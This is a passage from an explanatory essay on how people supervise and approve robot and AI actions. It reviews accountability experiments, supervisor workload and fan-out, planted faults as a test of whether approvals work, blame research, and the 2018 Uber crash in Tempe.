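The reminder asked doctors both to verify the information and to take responsibility for the decision, and the request to verify may have worked by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a fifth group that saw "please check this again" at every disagreement, with no mention of responsibility.

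Skitka's students ignored a roughly similar prompt, but they saw it with every direction, whether the direction was right or wrong. The doctors saw theirs only when their own answer differed from the machine's, which gave them a specific reason to look again.

A second difference between the groups is that, according to the protocol, doctors in the dynamic group saw how confident the AI was in its answer. Liu and Wu say that the groups differed only in how responsibility was allocated, but a confidence level could help a doctor decide which advice to follow, whoever is responsible.

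Some of the other results fit that explanation better than they fit Liu and Wu's. Doctors in the dynamic and equal groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, with no significant difference between the two groups. All four groups had started with similar accuracy. The doctors in the dynamic group must therefore have chosen better when to follow the AI, since they didn't follow it noticeably more or less than the equal group. They also reported a lighter mental load than the control group, whereas checking harder out of a sense of responsibility would more naturally have made the task feel heavier.

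The confidence figures are puzzling. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between confidence and correctness, scoring each diagnosis 1 if right and 0 if wrong. About 28% of the dynamic group's diagnoses were wrong. For the average gap to be 0.040, these doctors' confidence in their wrong diagnoses could have averaged no more than 14%, even if they were completely certain whenever they were right. Doctors rarely submit a final diagnosis they believe is almost certainly wrong. The figures more likely compare each doctor's average confidence with her average accuracy, which makes a small gap much easier to achieve.

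The equal group sizes are also surprising. According to the paper, a computer assigned each doctor by simple randomisation, like rolling a four-sided die for each one. That would divide 96 people into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts. The platform may have kept recruiting until each group had 24 usable participants, which would be harmless but isn't the procedure the paper describes.

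The records are also inconsistent about timing. ISRCTN lists the first participant's enrolment on 1 December 2025 and ethics approval on 27 December. The trial finished at the end of January 2026, and the registry added it in June. Liu and Wu say they recorded their outcomes and planned analyses on another site, AsPredicted, before collecting data. The protocol states only that they did so before formal analysis, and it cites a different AsPredicted record. None of this shows that anyone changed the outcomes to suit the results. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low and made an exception to the rule on registration, but advised readers to assess the claims carefully.

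An independent team should repeat the experiment before a hospital bases its approval process on it. The session took about ten minutes, roughly a minute per case, and no patient could come to harm.

The procedure would also be hard to copy with robots. Disagreement between doctor and machine triggered the prompt, so the doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. A nurse could do something similar by recording which medicine she expects before the cart's screen shows her what is in the drawer. But a porter who answers a robot's request to move usually has no view of her own about the corridor. And no prompt would appear if the nurse and the cart made the same mistake.

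### Judging the result or the method

Under outcome accountability, the hospital holds the porter accountable when a robot she released hits someone. Under process accountability, it asks how she decided to release the robot, especially whether she looked along the corridor first.

Earlier research mostly favoured judging the process. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found that accountability did most good when people learned of it before making up their minds, did not know what their audience thought, and answered to an audience interested in how they reached their judgements rather than only in the results. Wilkins describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify themselves to someone with a different position either gave the matter more complex thought or shifted their views. A porter who knows that the head of logistics wants deliveries on time may also shift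 their views, and approve more requests.

A much longer experiment qualifies that advice. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to one of four groups. Some were accountable for outcomes (the accuracy of their forecasts), some for process (how they reasoned), some for both, and some for neither. The accountable forecasters outperformed the others. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over the ten months. But process accountability led people to share knowledge that improved others' forecasts. People accountable for both shared knowledge better than the outcome group and forecast more accurately than the process group.

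Unlike most approvers, forecasters get a steady supply of results. They answer many questions, and the outcomes show who is good at it. A manager can learn much less from a porter's record. Suppose a porter handles 4,000 requests a year and one in 10,000 is wrong. If she never checks, she has about a 67% chance of approving no wrong requests that year. If she checks every time and catches 80% of errors, she has about an 8% chance of approving at least one. A hospital that punished porters for bad outcomes would therefore miss most careless porters and punish some careful ones.

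Process accountability avoids that problem if the hospital can see how the porter reaches her decision, but a log of button presses doesn't show this. If the hospital adds a box marked "I have checked the corridor", the porter can tick it without looking, so she would be accountable only for completing the form.

Harmless test requests would give a porter a reason to check, and could also bring her position closer to a forecaster's. If one request in 100 were a test, she would face 40 a year. A porter who never checked would approve all 40, and one who always checked would approve about eight. Her manager could therefore learn a good deal about her checking without waiting for an injury, and could ask about her method when her results were poor. No experiment has yet tried this with robot approvals, so the forecasting tournament offers only indirect support.

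### How far the findings carry over to robots

The people in these experiments worked at screens, and none supervised a physical robot. In Skitka's simulator, the evidence against a wrong instruction was always visible a few centimetres away, and the students knew it was accurate. Accountability could help by giving them a reason to look at it. The warehouse technician has nothing comparable to look at when a spill is far out on the warehouse floor.

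Simulated flights and written cases also leave little room for defensive stopping. Doctors had to submit a diagnosis for every case, so they could not protect themselves by declining, as a porter can by leaving a robot where it stands. Even a large gain in accuracy among accountable doctors would not show how many sound requests an accountable porter would refuse.

The penalties were also mild. The students and game players faced at most an awkward conversation, so the experiments cannot show what happens when an approver could lose her job over a mistake. The checking model suggests that defensive stopping begins when penalties are that severe.

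The experiments are most relevant to approvals in which the worker has good evidence and enough time to use it, such as a nurse comparing a label with a screen, and least relevant to a person watching ten robots on a tablet.

| Study | Task | Participants | Kind of accountability | Effect | Distance from robot work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, crew study | Simulated flight with an automated aid | 144 students, alone or in pairs | Shared duty to monitor; order to verify | No significant effect; explaining the errors reduced commission errors | Moderate: similar monitoring, but with reliable evidence on the same screen |
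| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Monitoring with an automated aid | Students | For overall performance or accuracy | Less automation bias | Moderate: similar monitoring, but little at stake |
| Shah and Bliss | Task with a decision aid that was 60% or 80% reliable | 52 students | Accountable or not | Fewer errors, according to Wilkins | Large: the aid was wrong far more often than a usable robot |
| Mosier and colleagues | Simulated flight | Airline pilots | Imposed by the researchers | No significant effect; pilots who felt accountable did better | Moderate: experienced professionals, but in a cockpit |
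| Wilkins | Resource-management game with a computer agent | 40 people | Expected interview | More sharing; no significant change in combined score | Large: no machine output to approve |
| Liu and Wu | Diagnosis with AI advice | 96 physicians | Statements and prompts about responsibility | No gain from full responsibility; higher accuracy with prompts at disagreements | Moderate for checking medicines, large for clearing a corridor |
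| Chang, Tetlock and colleagues | Ten-month forecasting tournament | More than 1,000 forecasters | For outcome, process or both | Accountable forecasters more accurate, especially when judged on outcomes | Large: many scored results and no machine to check |

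## Studies of people supervising several robots

A hospital that puts one porter in charge of ten carts limits how long she can spend on each request. Fan-out measures this trade-off. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich and bases it on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

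Each robot's cycle lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the porter for IT. With N robots she needs N × IT in every cycle, so she keeps up only while N × IT is no more than NT + IT. Dividing by IT gives the largest possible N:

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

If a robot runs alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 21 robots. If it needs 60 seconds, one person can supervise 11. A hospital porter who spends an extra 30 seconds looking along the corridor each time can therefore supervise only about half as many robots. If the hospital assigns her 21, she does not have time for the longer check, even if her job description requires it.

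At the limit of 21 robots, the supervisor has no spare time. Helping each robot for 30 seconds takes ten and a half minutes, which is exactly one cycle, so she can't walk anywhere or answer a nurse's question. The robots would also have to ask for help in perfect rotation, but real requests bunch together. If the time each robot runs without help and the time needed to help it both vary randomly around their averages, the standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer gives an average wait of about 95 seconds for a 30-second job. With ten robots, the average wait is about 19 seconds, and she is busy 46% of the time. If a faulty update stops all 21 robots at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

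In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how long a person took to fix things when a robot arm failed to reset its own practice task. From these single-robot runs, they estimated that an operator shared by ten such robots would spend between 8.5% and 30.8% of her time on these fixes, depending on the task. They warn that these averages don't rule out many alerts arriving at once or long waits for a robot.

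Published estimates of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at once, vary widely. In a simulated rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight robots. A hospital can't use these numbers to decide how many carts to give a porter. It has to time its own robots and checks, including the slow ones.

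Robots can also perform worse when they share one person's attention. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person guided robots as they pushed objects around to reach a target, an arrangement the researchers suggest for warehouses. Guiding four robots at a time cut the maximum time for 20 tasks from 100 minutes to 25, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often.

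### How robotaxi companies staff remote support

The same calculation applies to robotaxis. In 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. Those percentages imply a fan-out of 25 to 50, so Cruise had more assistants than the formula's minimum. An assistant would have been busy for 30% of her shift with 15 cars that each needed help 2% of the time, and for 80% of it with 20 cars that each needed help 4% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to what a company needs today, because they date from 2023 and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

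The authority given to human assistants matters as much as their number. Waymo (2024) explains in *Fleet response* that a car in a confusing situation can send a person a question, such as which lanes are closed. The person can answer or propose a path, but the car's software treats the response as one input among others and controls the car throughout.

A remote worker who tells a self-driving car whether a lane is open is supplying information rather than granting permission. It would be odd to hold her accountable for how the car then drove, though it would be fair to ask why she had reported a closed lane as open. A porter who releases a robot cart has more control over whether it moves, but hardly any over how it moves.

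### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-known evidence that one person can manage a very large group comes from military exercises funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In November 2021 they studied two commanders who took turns running a swarm of ground and air vehicles through a mock town at Fort Campbell. On the main days, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly.

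A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these signals into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts and was most frequent on the day official visitors came to watch, when the team launched everything at once. During the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken spell came soon afterwards and lasted three minutes and 35 seconds.

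The 3.1% figure is rough. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in the visual part of the workload with an average from an earlier model, although one of the commanders said this was the heaviest part. The noise meter kept failing, so the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones. Stress can also raise a person's heart rate when their workload hasn't increased. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so they were far more experienced than a porter in her first month.

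The commanders also had help. Colleagues in the field watched for safety hazards and changed batteries.

The commanders chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, rather than checking each vehicle's actions. Software could select suitable vehicles, which then planned their own routes. Adams, quoted by Oregon State University in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. On the visitors' day, the opening plan contained eight tactics for 91 vehicles, and the commander launched the first wave within seconds. Approving the 91 vehicles one at a time, at 30 seconds each, would have taken about 45 minutes, and the visitors had left by then.

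*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the same difference in general terms. When robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number, but it grows more slowly when one command can direct many robots. The exercise is therefore decent evidence that a trained dispatcher could send a large fleet of hospital carts on its rounds, but not that she could also vouch for each cart at each doorway. The workload estimates also do not show how many of the vehicles' mistakes the commanders missed.

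### Larger fleets, changing fleets and new operators

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what people know about the machines they supervise. Six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers stopped each seven-minute session three times, hid the display, and asked questions such as how many drones had halted and why.

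| Drones | Awareness of drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total, of 532 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | about 482 |

By the time they had ten drones, the pilots had lost track of much of what the drones were doing. A manager who looked only at the totals in the last column, which follow from the averages per drone, would still choose 15. With 15, the pilots tended to leave the drones alone and respond to alerts. This is a sensible way to cope, but it exposes them to omission errors whenever no alert comes. One of the licensed pilots said that 15 was a number "I only do in a simulator". Six pilots are too few to establish the number of drones at which awareness drops, and that number will differ for carts that move slowly and can stop safely.

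*From One to Many* (2024) found that people reported more emotional arousal when more of a swarm's robots were active. They also rated the task as more difficult, particularly in longer sessions.

Fleets change size during a shift, as robots charge, break down or move to another floor. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect workload in 34 people recruited online. Each person watched seven-second clips of coloured drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to report which of four colours it was and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

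After a small decrease, people generally rated their workload as high as, or higher than, when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower, as if they had eased into it. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, the lingering effect on workload disappeared, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases.

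Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use large changes to clear the lingering effects of earlier workload. That seems reasonable for a large decrease, but giving a porter eight more carts at once would be a bad idea, because accuracy fell after increases of that size. The differences were modest, Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests for them, and spotting a vanished dot is very different from judging whether a corridor is clear. Still, a hospital that moves carts between porters could easily add them a few at a time.

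Experience affects when people step in and whether their intervention helps. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* compared 11 novices, 11 people with some experience and 5 experienced operators as they supervised a simulated robot on four tunnel maps. Each participant could redirect the robot once per map, and the researchers had arranged for it to run into trouble on each one. After each intervention, they ran the simulation forward to measure how much more of the tunnels the robot explored.

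Novices stepped in earlier than the two more experienced groups, often before the robot could free itself. The robot did not explore a significantly larger area with the novices' help than it did alone, but it did explore more with help from the other two groups. On one map, the robot did better without anyone's help.

The novices did not seem to know this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8, while the middle group gave 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered that question. The statistics also appear to treat the 108 runs as coming from 108 different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Even so, a manager would be unwise to rely on a new porter's own sense that she is ready. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

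### When the screen leaves only one choice

A porter who supervises a single robot and has plenty of time may still have nothing to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simulated delivery drone. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 in the analysis. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. A sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

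Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions or only four, two or one. The screen greyed out the rest, supposedly because an AI system had classed them as unsafe. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone had experienced a failure before the researchers asked who was responsible.

People who could select only one action felt less morally responsible than people in each of the three groups that could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood the situation less well. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly among the other three groups.

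The one-action group also chose faster and was correct more often. The other three groups again did not differ significantly, which is surprising because guessing would succeed half the time with two actions but only a sixth of the time with six.

People's views of the AI's developer did not differ between groups. According to the paper's abstract, their views of the AI itself did not differ either, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. People generally assigned some moral responsibility to the AI. Faas and colleagues regard this as a mistake because it might lead an overseer to assume that the AI has already weighed the ethics.

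The gain in accuracy came from the AI. The one action it left was always the right one, so a person who chose it without assessing the situation would have had a perfect score. The experiment can't show how well people catch a wrong recommendation when a right alternative exists, because the AI never removed the right action while leaving a wrong one. People with six actions felt more responsible than those with one, but they made more mistakes because their choice was harder.

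Participants rarely rejected all the actions. The counts for the four groups add up to 50 out of about 2,800 decisions, though the paper's discussion gives 44. Faas and colleagues think this is because rejecting everything could not save the drone. A cart in a corridor, however, can usually stand still safely, so a porter can often solve the problem by refusing.

Many approval screens resemble the one-action version in the drone study. When a hospital cart needs permission to continue, the porter sees only an "approve" button, which she can press or leave. If the drone result carries over, she will feel less responsible for what follows, even though the log lists her as the person who decided. The hospital would then be relying on her sense of responsibility after its own screen had weakened it.

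A better screen would give the porter a second option that can prevent the harm, such as holding the cart, changing its destination or calling someone to look, along with the information she needs to choose. Because people felt just as responsible with two actions as with six, a designer might add a useless second button just to make her feel that the decision was hers. She would then blame herself more without having any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

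Sometimes only one action is safe, and the software can identify it reliably. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases. A hospital could reasonably let the cart proceed without the porter's approval, and save her attention for requests where she has information the cart lacks.

### Measuring whether approval works

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Most deployers will find it easier to count approvals, but that count can be nearly useless. Suppose two porters each handle 10,000 requests, ten of which are wrong, and each approves 9,990. The first porter checks every request and refuses eight of the wrong ones and, by mistake, two sound ones. The second never checks, and refuses ten sound requests because she is busy and doesn't want a cart in her way.

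| | Porter who checks | Porter who never looks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong requests refused (detection rate) | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound requests refused (false-stop rate) | 2 of 9,990 | 10 of 9,990 |

Both porters have the same approval rate and number of overrides in the log. To distinguish between them, the hospital needs to know which requests were wrong, and for real requests it usually finds out only after an accident.

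Harmless test requests, or planted faults, avoid this problem. A test might use a dummy bag labelled for another patient, or a request to move a cart that has a box in front of it. The cart's wheels stay locked, so approving the request does nothing, and the porter then gets a message saying that it was a test. The share of planted faults that she refuses is her detection rate. The hospital also needs her false-stop rate. A supervisor can work this out by examining the real requests she refuses, since there are usually few of them.

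Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Screeners need the practice because real weapons are so rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

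A worker who approves robots' requests may face errors far rarer than one in 100, and she may have less to look at than a luggage screener does. The luggage experiment supports planting faults, both to measure detection and to make wrong requests more common, which should itself help her notice them. But people in the experiment still missed nearly a third of the targets when these appeared at a rate of one in 100, which suggests that planting faults has limits. If the hospital stops the tests once the scores look good, it should expect detection to get worse again.

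The planted faults have to resemble real ones. If every planted fault is a mislabelled bag, the test measures how well nurses read labels, not how well they catch wrong doses. Staff may also learn to recognise the dummy bags. The hospital should tell them that it plants faults, but not when.

One person's score is imprecise. A porter who refuses 32 of 40 planted faults has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. It would be unfair to discipline her for scoring lower than a colleague who refused 35. Ten porters with the same overall rate across 400 tests would give an interval of about 76% to 84%, which is precise enough to judge the hospital's arrangements.

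Two other measures take less work and are useful if the hospital interprets them carefully: time per approval and the number of overrides. If comparing a label with a screen takes at least five seconds, and a nurse approves half her deliveries in under two, she can't be comparing those labels at the screen. She may have read them while unloading, though, so a manager should watch her work before drawing conclusions. A long approval time is weak evidence that she checked, because she may have been interrupted. A fall in overrides could mean that the robots have improved or that the staff have stopped looking, and the hospital can tell which only from the planted faults.

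The hospital can learn most by running the same tests under different conditions: by day and by night, with five carts per porter and with ten, and with the old screen and a new one. If the porters refuse 80% of the planted faults with five carts each and 50% with ten, adding a second porter would restore the higher rate more reliably than threatening them.

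## Who is blamed when an approved action does harm

If a porter releases a robot and it injures a patient, investigators can find her name in the log within minutes. They need much longer to find out who drew up the roster, chose the screen or approved last week's software update. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often look no further than the first person they identify. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

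One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

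The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers led with "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Those accidents came to light slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a well-publicised accident. This is plausible, but a few selected accidents can't show how common the pattern is. She also studies press coverage and public opinion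 rather than court rulings.

### The responsibility gap, and when blame is fair

Philosophers have also worried that nobody will be responsible. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns its own behaviour. Neither its maker nor its operator can then fully predict or control it, so blaming either seems unfair. Douer and Meyer think that advanced automation makes such a gap inevitable, and that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close it.

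The two worries are compatible, because if nobody is clearly responsible for an accident, people may blame the operator, who was closest to it. In a hospital, though, a true gap in responsibility should be rare. Even if nobody could have predicted that a cart would misread a particular glass door, somebody could have predicted that it would eventually misread something, and somebody decided how fast it may travel near patients. The difficulty is usually that many people each contributed a little to the accident, but only the operator's name is recorded beside the release.

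Blaming the person who approved an action is fair only if she had enough control and knowledge. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, define the ability to control a machine as having the competence, skill and opportunity to perceive a problem, choose a response and carry it out. An override button therefore doesn't give her enough control if she has half a second to press it. She must also have known of the danger or been able to find out. The Therac-25 technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients' complaints of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

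People can also lose control through their own choices. A porter who is watching a film when a cart's alert arrives may be unable to respond in time, but few people would accept that as an excuse. They would ask what she could have done earlier. To be consistent, they should ask the same about the manager who gave her twenty carts to watch.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Most people don't seem to apply the control condition. Beckers and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a partly automated car that suddenly asks its driver to take over and crashes when the driver fails to do so. In one story the driver had been watching the road, and in the others he or she had been looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

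People mainly blamed the driver. On a 100-point scale, they gave the vehicle about 65 points less blame than the driver, and its manufacturer about 56 points less. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't blame the driver less or the manufacturer more because of it. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. The researchers also compared short and long distractions, but this was a weak test because the "long" daydream lasted only "a few seconds" in the wording they printed.

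The title of supervisor may attract blame too. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people judged the supervisor of a supervised robot or AI system more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other parties who might be liable less responsible and less deserving of punishment when the system was supervised. If a hospital names a porter as a cart's supervisor, people could therefore blame her more and everyone else less, even if the title gives her no new powers.

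In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared an AI teammate with a human one. Their 1,801 participants considered a two-member team that makes a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, and were not told which member was at fault. Some imagined being on the team, and others judged somebody else.

| Study | People | Person judged | Mistake | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate | Difference |
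|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Someone else | Falsification or irresponsible lending | 65.6 | 51.4 | 14.2 |
| 2 | (same study) | Someone else | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Self | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 | Someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | (same study) | Self | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

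Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants held a human about ten points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the human was paired with AI. Participants also held themselves more responsible when paired with AI, although people normally prefer to blame others. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which left the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. Two other explanations, that people think AI has no mind and that working with AI threatens their self-worth, didn't account for the effect. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, so readers can't be sure that they fixed their analyses in advance, but all six comparisons showed a difference in the same direction.

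An MIT study, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), seems to contradict this. Its participants considered apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision. A contribution from a human adviser had about the same effect.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. The MIT study compares a person who gets advice with one who doesn't, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compare two kinds of teammate. Both findings could hold in the same hospital, where a porter who used to decide alone might get less blame once software advises her, and a porter whose colleague is replaced by a robot might get more.

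The findings still conflict on whether AI affects blame differently from a human in the same role. The MIT study found that AI and human advisers reduce blame about equally, while Nyilasy and colleagues found a ten-point difference between AI and human teammates. One possible reason is that the MIT participants knew who had made the final decision, while participants in the other study had to guess. Approving a robot's request is closer to the MIT case, because the log shows who made the decision.

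Findings on how much people blame the machine also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, and another in which they judged the crash more harshly when the car was automated.

All of these participants only read about the event. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, student factory inspectors worked with a machine themselves, and their ratings of their own responsibility broadly followed the entropy measure of their influence. In a later experiment, published in 2022, one person in each pair did a similar task with an automated aid while the other watched. Users and observers gave similar ratings of how much the user contributed. But the users attributed bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limitations,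 and the observers made too little allowance for the system's abilities when they judged the user's share.

Users' tendency to hold the system responsible conflicts with the bank studies, in which people with an AI teammate took on extra responsibility. The pairs experiment is closer to what happens on a ward, because its participants had just made a mistake, while those in the bank studies only imagined one. On the ward, the porter is the user and the manager who reviews the log is the observer. The manager is likely to overestimate how much the porter could have improved on the decisions of a cart that is nearly always right.

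### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. She became one of the first people a state prosecuted for failing to supervise a robot.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator's phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. Earlier that night, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. About six seconds before the impact she looked down again, and she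 looked up with one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber's engineers and managers had also made the car depend too heavily on its operator. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally calculated that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, the operator was supposed to intervene. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its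 system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

Five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on the tablet. A camera filmed her, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers. Managers had reason to check, because Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones in the eleven months to February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

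The threat of dismissal didn't stop Vasquez. In the checking model's terms, Uber had set a high personal loss but left the chance of detection very low. After the crash, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict on her or Uber.

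Prosecutors had to decide whether to charge Uber and Vasquez. The Maricopa County Attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) concluded without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She returned the case for a decision about Vasquez and asked for an expert analysis of the video, which she thought probably did not accurately show what had happened.

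Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, the date on the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023). The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. MLex's *Driver in Uber autonomous vehicle pleads guilty in Arizona crash* (2023) reports that the offence would become a misdemeanour only if she completed the sentence.

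The case for prosecuting Vasquez is strong. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, part of it on jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. She knew that the car was experimental and that Uber banned phones. Arizona forbids any driver to watch a video. No quota or roster made her stream a show, and she could have put the phone away at any point. A penalty is more likely to deter a choice like that than a momentary slip. Herzberg had never agreed to take part in a test, and Vasquez's attention was the protection that Uber had promised the public. If poor supervision excused Vasquez, it would excuse almost any careless employee, because employers rarely notice carelessness until it hurts someone.

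These arguments show that Vasquez was not just a scapegoat, since she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But they don't show why she alone should face a charge, and neither does Polk's letter, which gives no reasons for sparing the company. The prosecution also came too late to explain the safety improvements, although fear of legal action may have encouraged Uber to make them. Uber resumed testing with its new precautions in December 2018, more than four years before the plea.

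### The nurse and the dispensing cabinet

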